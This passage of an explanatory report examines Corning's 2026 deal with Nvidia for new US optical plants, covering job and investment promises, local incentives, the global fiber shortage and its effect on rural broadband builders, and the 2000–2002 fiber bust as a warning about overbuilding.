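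The supply agreement is a more plausible source of control, and its effect on rivals depends on how much of the new capacity Nvidia has reserved. Suppose Nvidia previously bought nothing from Corning's US plants. If the plants' connectivity capacity grows from 10 units to 100, Nvidia would have to take more than 90 to leave other customers with less than before. If fiber capacity grows from 100 units to 150, Nvidia would have to take more than 50, or a third of the new total.

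On these assumptions, Nvidia could reserve most of Corning's US connectivity output and still leave other buyers more than they had before. The share of fiber it could reserve without leaving them less is smaller. But rivals' demand is growing too, so they could run short well before Nvidia's share reached either level. They would also be no better off if Nvidia's money paid for expansion that Corning would have carried out anyway.

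Large customers can protect themselves with agreements of their own. Asianet Newsable reports that Corning signed four long-term, multibillion-dollar agreements in the third quarter, including ones with Verizon and AT&T, in addition to its agreements with Meta and two other hyperscalers. Each agreement makes it harder for Nvidia to dominate Corning's output, but may leave less capacity for customers too small to pay for it years in advance.

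## Where will the plants stand, and how many jobs will they bring?

By early December 2026, seven months after the deal, Corning and Nvidia had named two states for the three plants, North Carolina and Texas, but no specific sites. In October Corning announced a $585 million expansion in Wilmington, North Carolina, but that project is probably separate from the three plants. The 3,000 jobs are still only planned, and they may overlap with jobs Corning has promised in its deals with Meta and Amazon.

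### What have the companies disclosed about the sites?

In a statement on 1 December, NVIDIA wrote that Corning "plans to create more than 3,000 jobs at three new U.S. plants". It did not name a town for Corning, though it did for several other suppliers, including Greensboro, North Carolina, for Lumentum and Fort Worth, Texas, for the electronics manufacturer Wistron. On its website, NVIDIA gives only the two states for Corning but places Coherent's expansion in Sherman, Texas. The companies also did not disclose the size of the plants in May, according to Bisnow's *Nvidia, Manufacturer To Build 3 U.S. Plants To Support Data Centers*.

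The December statement suggests that none of the plants has opened, although its summary mentions partners "opening new factories". Nvidia wrote that Wistron's factory "has created" more than 500 jobs, while Corning only "plans to create" its 3,000. If Corning had opened a plant or hired hundreds of people for one, Nvidia would probably have mentioned it in a statement about new American jobs.

Corning has made more visible progress on two other optical projects in North Carolina.

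| Project | Site | Announced progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three plants with Nvidia | North Carolina and Texas, towns not announced | None |
| Cable plant with Meta | Hickory, North Carolina | Construction began on 31 March |
| Fiber plant expansion | Wilmington, North Carolina | County and city approved grants in October |

In October, Corning's finance chief, Ed Schlesinger, said the company had "steadily added capacity", Asianet Newsable reported. He was talking about Corning as a whole, so his remark isn't evidence of progress at the three plants.

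Corning's silence about the sites doesn't mean the plants are in trouble, because companies often keep a location quiet while they negotiate with local governments. In Wilmington, officials considered Corning's expansion under a code name, and Corning announced it only after the county and city had voted. Texas gives companies a particular reason to wait. Its main state grant goes to companies weighing Texas against sites in other states, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Governor Abbott announces massive AI tech investment in North Texas*. Corning gave up some bargaining power by naming two states in May, but it did not reveal which state would get two of the three plants, and towns within each state can still compete.

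The plans are hard to check without a known site. Building permits, environmental permits and local tax agreements are filed by location, so an outsider needs to know at least the county to find them. Corning could already have started work without announcing it, but three factories employing an average of 1,000 people each would be hard to hide for long.

Wistron's project gives a rough idea of the possible pace. KERA News' *'We're going to power AI'* (2026) reported that Fort Worth approved the project's tax breaks in June 2025 and that the first factory opened in July 2026. If Corning won similar approvals in January 2027 and took the same 13 months, a plant would open in February 2028. Corning could save time by using an existing building or the methods that let it open its connectivity plant in Pune about nine months after breaking ground. A plant that makes preforms would probably take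 longer.

### What is Corning building in Wilmington?

Corning plans to spend $585 million expanding its optical fiber plant in Wilmington, on the North Carolina coast, and to create 414 jobs over five years. It announced the project on 21 October 2026, according to WWAY's *Corning announces $585 million Wilmington expansion, adding 414 jobs* (2026). The company expects to finish construction by the end of 2028 and to pay the new workers more than $85,000 a year on average, according to WHQR's *New Hanover County commissioners unanimously approve $3 million economic incentive package* (2026).

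The county commissioners approved their grant on 19 October. The city council approved $2 million the next day, Doherty (2026) reports in *Wilmington City Council approves $2 million in incentives for proposed Corning expansion*. The county will pay up to $600,000 a year and the city up to $400,000, each for five years. WHQR mentions no state grant, so the combined $5 million may not be all the public money Corning receives.

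Corning gets the county's money only if it meets targets for both jobs and investment. The jobs must be full-time and in the Wilmington area, and Corning must keep them through 2031. Scott Satterfield, who runs the local business development agency and presented the project, said the county would pay nothing until Corning had met the terms.

The county's finance chief, Eric Credle, predicted that the expansion would bring in more than $3 million in extra property tax by the end of the fourth year. He expected the county to lose money on the agreement in the first year, gain money every year after that, and recover the first-year loss by the end of the third year.

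This calculation assumes that Corning would not have expanded in Wilmington without the grant. Commissioners pointed out that the company could take its business elsewhere, and it has another fiber plant in Concord, North Carolina, and several abroad. But the county and city are offering less than 1% of the project's cost, and Corning already has a plant and trained staff in Wilmington. If Corning would have expanded there anyway, the county would have collected the same tax without paying the $3 million.

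### Is Wilmington one of the three plants?

The Wilmington project is probably not one of the three plants. In May, Nvidia and Corning promised "three new advanced manufacturing facilities", while the Wilmington project enlarges an existing plant. Wilmington also makes fiber, whereas Nvidia wrote in December that the three plants will manufacture optical connectivity, a detail the companies had not given in May. Nvidia may have used "connectivity" loosely, since this was one sentence in a long statement about many suppliers. WHQR does not mention Nvidia in its report on the county's vote, but local officials had little reason to discuss Corning's customers.

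Wilmington is more likely to help meet the other promise in the May announcement, to increase US fiber capacity by more than 50%. North Carolina is the only US state where Corning makes fiber, and its fiber plants there are in Wilmington and Concord, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Governor Cooper Announces Corning Optical Communications Will Create 200 Jobs*. Unless one of the three new plants also makes fiber, most of the increase would have to come from these two sites.

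Corning expects to finish construction in Wilmington only a year before Nvidia's supply agreement seems to end in December 2029. That is late for a project built mainly for Nvidia, but some production lines could start earlier, and the companies could extend the agreement. Corning's other large customers could also use the fiber.

If Wilmington counted as one of the three plants, the other two would have to provide nearly 2,600 jobs to bring the total to 3,000. That is about 1,300 each, well above the roughly 750 people who work at Corning's existing cable plant in Hickory.

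### Can the job promises be added together?

Corning and its partners announced four sets of new US jobs in 2026.

| Month | Partner | New jobs | Place |
|---|---|---:|---|
| January | Meta | about 750 to 1,000 | North Carolina |
| May | Nvidia | more than 3,000 | North Carolina and Texas |
| June | Amazon | 1,000 | North Carolina |
| October | None named | 414 | Wilmington |

The total is about 5,200 to 5,400, but only if nobody has counted a job twice. The wording of the announcements makes that unlikely.

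The Meta figure is an estimate from a percentage. In January, Corning and Meta wrote that their agreement "supports Corning's projected employment growth in North Carolina by 15 to 20 percent", from a base of more than 5,000 people. That growth is for Corning's whole workforce in the state, and Meta's order is one reason for it. When construction began in Hickory in March, the companies wrote only that the expansion "could" increase employment by that much.

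Amazon was firmer, writing that its agreement "creates 1,000 jobs" at Corning's North Carolina facilities. But 1,000 is also the top of the range in the Meta announcement (20% of 5,000). The two figures could include many of the same jobs, and either could include the 414 jobs in Wilmington.

Such double counting could happen without anyone lying. A worker who runs a drawing tower may make fiber for Meta in the morning and for Amazon in the afternoon. Both companies can reasonably say that their orders support the job, though Corning has hired only one person.

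The Nvidia figure may also overlap with the others. The May announcement did not specify whether all 3,000 jobs would be at the three new plants. If some are at existing sites, the total could be as low as 3,000. Nvidia's December statement places them all at the new plants. If that is right, and Amazon's 1,000 jobs are at other sites, Corning would have to create at least 4,000 jobs. The total could be exactly 4,000 if the Meta and Wilmington jobs are among Amazon's 1,000.

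Tracking Corning's total workforce in North Carolina would be a better test than tracking each promise separately, and would also account for any jobs cut at other sites in the state. Growth of 15 to 20% would bring the workforce to about 5,750 to 6,000. If Amazon's jobs are additional, the total should reach 6,750 to 7,000, not counting jobs at the new plants with Nvidia. New jobs in Texas will be harder to check because Corning has not published a comparable starting figure there.

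None of the companies gave a date for the 3,000 jobs. Wilmington's 414 jobs will take five years to fill. If hiring at the three plants also took five years, counting from December 2026, Corning would fill the last positions in late 2031.

### How much would 3,000 jobs cost?

Corning plans to invest about $1.4 million per new job in Wilmington. At that rate, 3,000 jobs would cost $4.2 billion, about twice what Corning expects to spend on buildings and equipment across all its businesses in 2026. The $1.5 billion that Nvidia had almost certainly paid by June would fund only about 1,060 jobs.

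The new plants are therefore unlikely to resemble Wilmington. Nvidia's December statement suggests that they will mostly assemble connectivity products, which takes more labor and would better explain the 3,000 jobs.

Two electronics projects in Texas give other possible ratios of jobs to investment. Wistron is investing $761 million in two Fort Worth plants that will assemble and test Nvidia's AI computers and employ more than 800 people. The Taiwanese manufacturer LITEON plans to make power systems and other equipment for AI data centers in McKinney, near Dallas. FOX 7 Austin reported that the first phase will cost $307 million and create 500 jobs.

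| Project | Investment per job | Known public support per job | Cost of 3,000 jobs at the same ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Corning, Wilmington | $1.41 million | $12,100 | $4.2 billion |
| Wistron, Fort Worth | $0.95 million | $38,400 | $2.9 billion |
| LITEON, first phase | $0.61 million | $7,200 | $1.8 billion |

The public support in the table consists of county and city grants for Corning, the city's ten-year tax reduction for Wistron, and, for LITEON, a $3.5 million state grant and a $100,000 bonus for hiring veterans. The true figures could be higher because the table leaves out Wistron's tax break from Denton County and any local support LITEON may receive.

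None of these projects closely matches a connector plant. An expansion like Wilmington can use land and buildings Corning already has, which lowers the investment per job, but it also needs fewer new managers and maintenance workers, which raises it. Investment per job can also change within one project. LITEON expects to eventually invest $919 million in McKinney and create slightly more than 600 jobs, so the later phases would add about $612 million but little more than 100 jobs.

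Still, a cost of roughly $2 billion to $3 billion for the three plants would fit Corning's budget much better than $4.2 billion, especially if the company spread the work over several years. It would also be consistent with the multibillion-dollar prepayment Huang described. Corning could spend less if the lines need mostly hand tools and polishing machines, or more if it automates them to offset American wages. Automation would also make it harder to reach 3,000 jobs.

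Subsidies for the plants could vary just as widely. At Wilmington's rate per job, Corning would get about $36 million from local governments for 3,000 jobs. At the rate of Fort Worth's tax break for Wistron, it would get $115 million. Corning has not announced any incentives for the three plants.

### What will the jobs pay?

Corning and Nvidia promised "high-paying" jobs in May but gave no wage figure. The only recent figure for one of Corning's optical plants is the average wage of more than $85,000 in Wilmington. Pay at the new plants may be lower, because assembly workers probably make up a larger share of the staff in a connector plant.

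The average wages planned for Corning's earlier North Carolina projects varied widely by county. For a 200-job expansion in Catawba County, which includes Hickory, the company promised an average of $55,000, about 25% above the county average of $43,920. The North Carolina Department of Commerce (2017) announced averages of $65,999 for a site in Durham County and $33,771 for one in Edgecombe County, both in line with local wages. These projects are several years old, so similar jobs would probably pay more today.

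The difference matters to towns that hope to attract the plants. Corning would pay 3,000 workers $255 million a year if they earned $85,000 each, but $165 million if they earned $55,000. An average can also mislead job seekers, since a few well-paid engineers can raise it far above what most assembly workers earn.

### Who will train the workers?

Corning already has a training program for fiber-optic technicians at Catawba Valley Community College in Hickory, and Amazon has agreed to help expand it. Students practice handling fiber, testing it and joining two strands by melting their ends together, a technique called fusion splicing. They also learn to build networks, according to WireNet's *Corning and Amazon expand partnership for U.S. data center growth*.

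Much of this training suits workers who install fiber in streets and data centers at least as well as those who make it in factories. Splicing, for example, is a basic skill for network installers, while workers in a connector plant spend more time gluing, polishing and inspecting. Amazon said the program would help home and business fiber networks as well as manufacturing. It did not say how many students would be admitted, so the program's contribution to Corning's hiring is unknown. The program is in Hickory, about 200 miles from Wilmington and much farther from Texas.

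Nvidia announced its own training in December, including pilot courses at North Carolina Agricultural and Technical State University and Houston City College. Its new certificates cover power, cooling, rack installation and cabling in data centers, so they prepare people to use Corning's products rather than make them.

### Will the promised jobs arrive?

North Carolina's Job Development Investment Grant pays a company only after two state departments have verified that it met its targets for jobs and investment, according to Area Development's *Corning Incorporated Plans Major Expansion at Edgecombe County-Durham Plant Sites*. The state bases the payments partly on the taxes the new jobs generate. In 2017, it authorized up to $3.2 million over 12 years for the Durham project. The Texas Enterprise Fund also ties its grants to commitments on jobs and investment.

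These rules protect taxpayers better than they protect workers. If Corning created only half the jobs it promised, a government could withhold its grant, but the town would still lack the other half. Meeting the targets also doesn't show that the grant caused the investment, because a company that would have built the plant anyway can meet them and collect the same money.

In June, ABC News' *Nvidia's Huang pledges AI will boost manufacturing jobs* (2026) described Texas as a test of Huang's pledge that AI would create factory work. The first results come from Wistron, whose two plants are supposed to create more than 800 jobs. By December, less than five months after the opening, NVIDIA counted more than 500 jobs at Wistron's Fort Worth factory. That is a promising start, particularly if the figure covers only one of the two plants.

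Wistron's progress shows that a supplier working with Nvidia can turn a promise into hundreds of jobs within about 18 months of local approval. It is weaker evidence about Corning, which has promised nearly four times as many jobs and has not yet said where any of them will be. Corning's promise would be much easier to judge if the company named a site and signed an incentive agreement, because such agreements usually set yearly job targets, a minimum wage level and a deadline for meeting them.

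## Who else needs the fiber, and will the plants ease the shortage?

Phone companies, rural broadband providers and makers of military drones compete with AI data centers for fiber, and the three plants will probably do little for any of them before 2028. In October 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that worldwide demand for fiber would reach 577 million km this year, counting each strand separately, and exceed supply by 180 million km, according to Asianet Newsable's *GLW, VZ, COHR In Focus As AI Fiber Shortage Drives Prices Higher* (2026). TrendForce expects the shortage to last until at least 2028.

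On those figures, buyers will get about 69% of the fiber they want. Existing factories cannot close the gap because they already run at 92% of capacity, and running at full capacity would add only about 35 million km. Stocks have fallen from four months of supply in 2024 to one month. The true gap may be smaller than TrendForce's figure, since buyers who fear a shortage often place the same order with several suppliers.

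On December 1, YOFC, a large Chinese producer, told investors that fiber for AI data centers was still in short supply but that future demand was uncertain, according to 证券时报's *长飞光纤：与人工智能数据中心相关光纤光缆供应偏紧 但未来需求存不确定性* (2026).

### Are data centers causing the shortage?

Data centers are only part of the cause of the fiber shortage. TrendForce estimates that they account for 18% to 20% of demand this year, or 104 to 115 million km, and expects their share to be 30% to 35% in 2027.

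Drones may use more. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides fly drones that unwind a strand of fiber behind them, which carries video and commands so the enemy cannot jam the connection by radio. The Chinese investment bank Huatai Securities estimates that drone makers could buy 146 million km of fiber in 2026, up 155% from last year, according to *FT*, Minval Politika's summary of a Financial Times report.

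That would be an increase of about 89 million km. Data-center demand is growing by 69% this year, according to 中财网's *移动普缆二采价涨九成 光纤行业景气周期开启* (2026). Applying that rate to TrendForce's figures gives an increase of only 42 to 47 million km. The estimates come from different firms, which may not count drone fiber the same way, but they suggest that drones have added at least as much to world demand as AI has.

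AI matters more in the United States. *CRU introduces monthly optical fibre price reporting in response to market volatility* (Patidar, 2026) attributes the rise in US prices to demand from hyperscalers, which came when US preform and drawing capacity was already fully in use.

### Did one type of fiber really go from 32 to 240 yuan?

Many reports say the Chinese price of a common fiber rose from 32 to 240 yuan per kilometer in a year. The rise is probably real, but there is little evidence for the exact figures, and the fiber is not the most common type.

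The figures are for G.657.A2, a fiber that tolerates tight bends and so suits crowded data centers and drones. GMT8 Press seems to have published them first, quoting a manager at one producer in Jiangsu province. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Boom Sends China's Optical Fiber Market Soaring* (2026) attributed the same two numbers to "industry sources" in June, and 广州日报's *算力成光纤行业第一增长引擎* (2026) repeated them in November without a source. All three reports probably give the same company's prices.

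Other evidence supports a rise of about that size. The Financial Times reported in November that drone fiber had risen from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometer since spring, according to Fakti.bg's *Financial Times.: Optical-fiber cables for drones have become seven times more expensive*. At 7 yuan to the dollar, $30 is 210 yuan, so the price seems to have stayed high, though the dates don't quite fit because the Chinese reports had the price at 240 yuan by June. TrendForce expects bend-resistant fiber to average more than five times its 2025 price this year, which is compatible with a higher peak.

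The most common type of fiber, G.652.D, which phone companies use, has become about five times as expensive (see the table for other prices). CRU's index tracks its price in China, India, Europe and the United States.

| Product | Before | After | Multiple |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| G.657.A2 fiber, China | 32 yuan (2025) | 240 yuan (by June 2026) | 7.5 |
| Drone fiber | about $4 (spring 2026) | nearly $30 (November 2026) | about 7 |
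| G.652.D fiber, China | under 20 yuan (early 2025) | nearly 100 yuan (mid-2026) | about 5 |
| CRU's global index | 78.6 (March 2025) | 263.0 (March 2026) | 3.3 |
| Ordinary cable, China Mobile | about 54 yuan (previous tender) | 102.56 yuan (September 2026) | 1.9 |

The same towers can draw both types of fiber. Patidar explains that Chinese producers moved capacity to G.657.A2, which earned them more, and so made less G.652.D. Indian producers also had trouble getting germanium and helium.

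Large customers pay much less than the prices in the headlines, as the last row shows. China Mobile had to raise its price ceiling by 8.5% after its first tender failed, but it still bought about 69 million km of fiber in finished cable for roughly the mid-year market price of bare fiber alone.

### How long do buyers wait?

In May, Tom's Hardware reported fiber delivery times of about 20 weeks for large buyers and up to a year for small ones. Ribbon cable, in which the fibers are bonded side by side, took more than 60 weeks, according to Fierce Network's *Here’s how big the fiber shortage really is*. Data centers favor it because it saves space and is easier to splice. Cheri Beranek, who runs the fiber-hardware company Clearfield, said that anything with more than 432 strands was hard to get, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Amazon and Corning in Multi-Billion-Dollar Fiber Infrastructure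 Deal in North Carolina*.

### Why are rural providers competing with hyperscalers?

The federal BEAD program gives states $42.45 billion for broadband in underserved areas. States plan to use it to bring fiber to nearly 2.5 million homes and businesses. The Build America, Buy America Act (BABA) requires that fiber to come from US factories. BEAD builders therefore have to buy from the same few US plants that hyperscalers want to use, while hyperscalers can buy fiber from any country.

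The conflict became public in March 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Some BEAD Winners Seeing Tight Fiber Market* (2026) reported that suppliers had canceled orders from two BEAD providers. One had ordered in November 2025 to be safe. It learned of the cancellation only a few weeks before the report and was given little explanation. The wait for its usual cable was now a year. The other provider's quotes were about 40% higher than when it applied for its grant. A distributor said that in some cases the cable makers could not get enough qualifying glass.

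On 16 March, the manufacturers Corning, Prysmian, AFL and Lightera replied in a joint statement that the US industry could supply BEAD "for its entire duration". Converge Digest's *U.S. Fiber Makers Pledge BEAD Supply as AI Demand Surges* interpreted this as an attempt to prevent BABA waivers, which would let BEAD builders use imported fiber. Corning's Michael O'Day estimated that BEAD, even at its peak, would need less than 5% of US fiber capacity.

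That estimate is plausible if rural cables contain few strands. States expect to lay just under 500,000 miles of fiber for BEAD, according to Fierce Network. If that figure counts miles of cable, the cables average 24 strands, and builders spread the work evenly over four years, they would need about 4.8 million km of strand a year. That would be 5% of capacity if US plants could make about 97 million km a year. If the cables averaged 72 strands, capacity would have to be 290 million km a year, which is hard to believe because it is nearly three-quarters of the world supply implied by TrendForce's figures.

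The manufacturers and the rural providers could both be right. If US plants are full, manufacturers would have to put BEAD orders ahead of larger ones for BEAD to get the 5% of output it needs. The statement also covered only capacity, and a provider with a fixed grant can still fail if the price is too high.

### What happened after March?

Prices kept rising, and in July CoBank, a lender to rural utilities, reported increases of up to 50% since January. In August the head of the federal agency that runs BEAD had no plans to waive the US-made rule, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Buildout Worsening Supply Costs, Permit Worries, ISPs Say* (2026).

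At the same event, AT&T's Giulia McHenry said that a large data center uses as much fiber as AT&T lays in a year. McHenry must have meant a very large campus, because the 240,000 km of strand in the earlier example of a 100,000-GPU cluster would provide only 77 meters for each of the 3.1 million rural locations that AT&T's network reached in 2025.

By September, 20 of 63 rural electric cooperatives had given up their BEAD grants, Neenan (2026) reports in *Nearly One in Three Co-ops Turning Down BEAD Money, NRECA Says*. One supplier had raised its price for US-made fiber by 40% in August alone, and one state had asked for a waiver. The cooperatives left partly because of fiber and partly because they objected to rules about utility poles.

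In November, Maryland's broadband director said construction costs had risen 40% since June 2025, and in some cases 70% (Saxena, 2026, *In Maryland and Minnesota, a Cheaper BEAD is Costing More*). Those costs include labor and equipment as well as fiber.

A further round of grants may be harder to use. Keith (2026) explains in *BEAD Enters Cleanup Phase With More Broadband Gaps to Fill* that the government will cap each state's money at the average cost per location in its original plan. Those averages predate much of the price rise and include cheap satellite connections.

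Building has begun anyway. Leamer reports in *Can America Build AI and Rural Broadband at the Same Time?* that the provider REV Fiber broke ground near Baton Rouge in October on what Louisiana officials call the largest BEAD project in the country. The manufacturers have so far kept BEAD going, but some of its providers have still faced higher prices or delays.

### Could other manufacturers fill the gap?

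Corning has few US rivals that make the glass itself. The distributor in the March report named only the Italian company Prysmian and OFS, which is now part of Japanese-owned Lightera. AFL was not named, so it may have to buy qualifying glass for its BEAD cables from the others.

AFL's parent company, Fujikura of Japan, is investing 300 billion yen, roughly $2 billion, to triple its production, according to Spider's Web's *AI pożera światłowody. Szykujcie się na podwyżki* (2026). The report gives no breakdown by country, and only glass from a US plant would qualify for BEAD. Prysmian and Lightera joined the March statement, but that statement relied on capacity the companies already had.

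China has far more capacity. Its companies hold more than 45% of the world market, and YOFC alone has almost 14%, according to 广州日报. In the first seven months of 2026, the value of China's fiber and cable exports rose 351% and their average price rose 204%. These figures imply that the quantity exported grew by about 48% and that most of the extra money came from higher prices.

How Chinese fiber can help American buyers depends on the rules they face. A tariff raises the price of imports but still allows them. Fiber that cost 20 yuan before the shortage would have cost 25 with a 25% tariff, a small increase compared with the market price's rise to almost 100 since then. BABA bars imported fiber from BEAD projects unless the government grants a waiver, so Chinese exports can help rural builders only indirectly, if data centers buy them and leave more US fiber for others.

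A waiver would help more directly. Some cable makers told Ashley Travers of the Fiber Broadband Association that they could get glass abroad and wanted permission to use it, according to Fierce Network. Using foreign glass would shorten the wait but might not save much money, since prices have risen in every region CRU tracks.

### The proposed ban on Chinese transceivers

The US Federal Communications Commission is also working on a ban on imports of new Chinese models of transceivers, a component Corning does not make. Officials fear Beijing could use the devices to steal data or disrupt data centers. Microsoft and other companies have lobbied against the ban, Reuters reported in November (*Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech*, The Business Times).

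Chinese companies have about two-thirds of the world transceiver market, and Coherent and Lumentum are too small to replace them. A sudden ban could slow data center construction and so temporarily reduce demand for fiber. But the commission is considering banning only modules of 3.2 terabits per second, which should not be widely available until 2028, and full enforcement could wait until 2029, according to BOL News' *Microsoft Opposes US Ban on Chinese AI Data Center Parts*. This milder ban would give US transceiver makers time to expand and could make co-packaged optics more attractive.

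### Will the new plants help other buyers?

The plants could make fiber scarcer for other buyers at first, since they will probably produce connectivity products, which use fiber. In the earlier hypothetical case, Corning's US fiber output rises from 100 units to 150, but its connectivity lines use 100 units instead of 10, so the fiber left for other buyers falls from 90 units to 50.

This would not happen if the new lines only replaced assembly work now done in Mexico. A rural cable maker already cannot get the fiber that Corning sends to Reynosa for assembly, so assembling it in Texas instead would not reduce the cable maker's supply any further.

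Corning has also promised much of its future output to large customers. Its September agreement with Verizon covers about 129 million km of fiber from 2027 to 2032, according to 聯合新聞網's *2026年光纖現貨報價倍數攀升 資料中心需求短缺恐延續至2028年*. That is 21.5 million km a year, more than four times what all of BEAD would need with 24-strand cables. If Corning's US plants now make less than 43 million km a year, a 50% increase in their output would not cover even Verizon's order. Verizon would probably have bought some of this fiber from Corning anyway, so the order adds less than 21.5 million km a year to demand. But Corning also has to supply AT&T, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

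The expansion is also too small to end the world shortage. A 50% increase would add 180 million km a year only if Corning's US plants already made 360 million km, almost as much as TrendForce's figures imply for all the world's factories combined.

The best argument that the plants will help is that the rural program needs less than 5% of US capacity, so even a small shift in supply would matter. If a hyperscaler gets its cables from Corning's new lines, it may stop buying from smaller cable makers, which could then sell to rural providers. But the plants could also increase demand for fiber. Corning could not meet demand for some connectivity products in July, and if missing connectors are delaying data centers, a larger supply would let owners build faster.

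Any relief is also likely to come late. Corning expects to finish its Wilmington fiber expansion at the end of 2028. *AI算力驱动光通信迭代，算力需求将迎十万倍量级提升* (周, 2026) reports that Wen Ku, who heads the China Communications Standards Association, warned in October that companies rushing to expand could all bring new capacity online in two or three years and push prices down. That drop would come in late 2028 or 2029, when BEAD builders, who generally have four years to finish, may already have bought most of their cable.

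## Could Corning be building too much?

Corning could be building too much, although a slump would probably do it less damage than in 2001 and 2002, when the last fiber boom ended. Customers now pay for part of its new capacity in advance, and Corning is investing a much smaller share of its sales than it did then. The advance payments limit what it can lose on a plant, but they don't guarantee that the plant will have enough orders. If spending on AI falls, most of Corning's data-center customers would probably cut their orders at about the same time.

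### The boom and bust of 2000

In the late 1990s, phone and internet companies were buying fiber for new networks faster than manufacturers could comfortably supply it. Corning had put Weeks, now its chief executive, in charge of a new fiber business, and investors valued the company at nearly $100 billion in 2000, according to Fortune. Corning's fiber and cable sales rose about 70% that year, or 42% excluding acquisitions.

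Corning responded by adding capacity. In December 2000 it announced a new fiber plant in Oklahoma City and a $450 million expansion in Concord, North Carolina, that was supposed to make the plant there the world's largest of its kind. It planned to raise output by 25% a year through 2004 and to employ more than 6,500 people in North Carolina by then. Today it has just over 5,000 employees in the state.

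Corning's quarterly sales peaked at $2.1 billion at the end of 2000 and fell to $736 million two years later, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cleaning Up*. The volume of fiber and cable it sold rose by about 30% in the first half of 2001, then fell by about 50% in the second half.

In October 2001 Corning announced that it would idle its fiber production and raised its planned job cuts from 8,000 to 12,000, as Light Reading's *Fiber giant announces a $220 net loss* (2001) reported. John Loose, then chief executive, described the decline as a series of "body blows".

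The table gives the main figures from Corning's *2002 Form 10-K* (2003). The telecommunications total includes a smaller business that the table does not list.

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | Change, 2000 to 2002 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fiber and cable sales | $2.88 billion | $2.89 billion | $0.86 billion | −70% |
| Hardware and equipment sales, including connectors | $1.02 billion | $0.82 billion | $0.55 billion | −46% |
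| Photonic technologies sales, such as amplifiers | $1.05 billion | $0.55 billion | $0.11 billion | −89% |
| All telecommunications sales | $5.19 billion | $4.46 billion | $1.63 billion | −69% |
| Capital spending, whole company | $1.49 billion | $1.74 billion | $0.36 billion | −76% |
| Employees | 40,400 | 30,300 | 23,200 | −43% |

Corning's spending on buildings and equipment peaked in 2001, the year its market collapsed, because it was still paying for projects it had started during the boom. Spending peaked that year even though Corning cut its original budget of $2.5 billion.

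Corning sold less than half as much fiber and cable in 2002 as in 2001, and its prices fell by double-digit percentages. Worldwide demand fell by about 50%, to 55 million km, and North American demand fell by about 65%, according to Lightwave's *Corning estimates fiber market down 50% in 2002; optical systems down 60%* (2003).

Of the five fiber plants that Corning ran in 2000, only Wilmington stayed open. Corning closed the plants in Wales, Germany and Australia, and stopped production at Concord but kept that plant ready to restart. In July 2002 it canceled the second Concord expansion and the Oklahoma City plant, which was less than 10% complete, according to *Corning Cancels Oklahoma City and Concord Facility Plans*. By then it had also cut more than 970 jobs in Wilmington and Hickory, GlobeSt (2002) reported. Those are the two North Carolina cities where it is expanding now.

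Corning lost $5.5 billion in 2001 and $1.3 billion in 2002. Overbuilding caused only part of these losses. About $4.6 billion of the charges in 2001 were for two optical-component businesses that Corning had bought at boom prices the year before. Its shares fell 99%, from a high of $113.11 in 2000 to a low of $1.10 in 2002.

### How long did the recovery take?

Recovery took much longer than Corning predicted. At the end of 2001 its managers expected telecommunications to start recovering within about a year. A year later they expected growth to return by 2005.

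Corning did not announce until April 2007 that it would reopen part of the Concord plant, after fiber market volume had grown by more than 15% a year for two years. The restart would take another six to nine months, according to Lightwave's *Corning to partially reopen Concord, NC-based fiber manufacturing facility* (2007). Concord therefore made no fiber for about five years.

The plant is now one of Corning's two US fiber sites, so it was not a complete waste. Investors who bought at the 2000 peak had to wait until 2026 for the shares to pass it, and by 4 December, at about $111, the shares were slightly below it again.

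### How strong is demand now?

Demand is very strong and accelerating. Corning's optical sales rose 44% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, to $2.38 billion, after rising 32% in the second. Sales to data centers and other enterprises rose 84%, after rising 65% in the second quarter, and sales of products for generative AI more than doubled, according to Asianet Newsable and Converge Digest.

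Corning is also becoming more dependent on fiber-optic products. In January, CNA's *Corning forecasts first-quarter sales above estimates on strong optical fiber demand* (2026) put them at nearly 40% of revenue. ABC Money gives 45% for the first half of the year, and the share was about 47% in the third quarter.

But fast growth is weak evidence that demand will last. Corning's fiber and cable sales grew at almost the same rate in 2000, 42% excluding acquisitions, and its volumes were still rising a few months before they halved.

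The present shortage is also weaker evidence than it seems, because fear of a shortage makes customers order early. In January, Fortune quoted the market strategist Boloor, who expected more hyperscalers to sign supply deals because data center investors "really fear that shortages are going to show up". Some of this year's orders may be for fiber that customers would otherwise have bought in 2027 or 2028.

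### Can Corning reach $40 billion?

At its investor day in May, Corning set targets for its annual sales rate, which is one quarter's sales multiplied by four. The targets are $20 billion at the end of this year, $30 billion two years later and $40 billion at the end of 2030.

Corning has already met its target for 2026 by one measure but not by another. Its "core" sales, which it adjusts itself, were $5.08 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $20.3 billion. ABC Money points out that sales under standard accounting rules were $4.855 billion, an annual rate of $19.4 billion. Corning expects core sales of $5.2 billion to $5.3 billion in the fourth quarter.

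Some reports in May put Corning's 2030 sales target at $35 billion instead of $40 billion. The most likely explanation is that they used a more cautious version of the plan. In earlier years Corning published both an internal plan and a lower one that allowed for setbacks, and Asianet Newsable describes the $40 billion target as part of the internal plan. $40 billion also fits the 19% annual growth that Converge Digest reports, because sales growing 19% a year double in four years. Reaching $35 billion would take growth of about 15% a year.

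The later targets require a much larger optical business. Corning's other products bring in about $10.8 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. To reach $40 billion with those sales flat, Corning would have to triple its optical sales, from $9.5 billion a year to about $29 billion. Growth in the other products would lower that figure. Solar sales, for example, rose 37% in the third quarter, although production increased more slowly than Corning had planned.

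These targets are not orders. If Corning built enough capacity for $40 billion of sales and got $30 billion, it would have built too much, even though its sales had grown. The three plants with Nvidia are only part of its larger plan.

### How advance payments work

Corning protects itself mainly by making customers share the cost of new capacity. When CNBC asked Weeks in October whether the telecom bubble could happen again, he said Corning often asks customers for cash up front to help pay for expansions, Asianet Newsable reports.

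The customer commits to buy certain products over several years and pays a deposit, which Corning deducts from later bills, as with the deposit that almost certainly came from Nvidia. Corning returns the money only as the customer buys the promised volumes, according to finanzen.at's *Corning* (2026).

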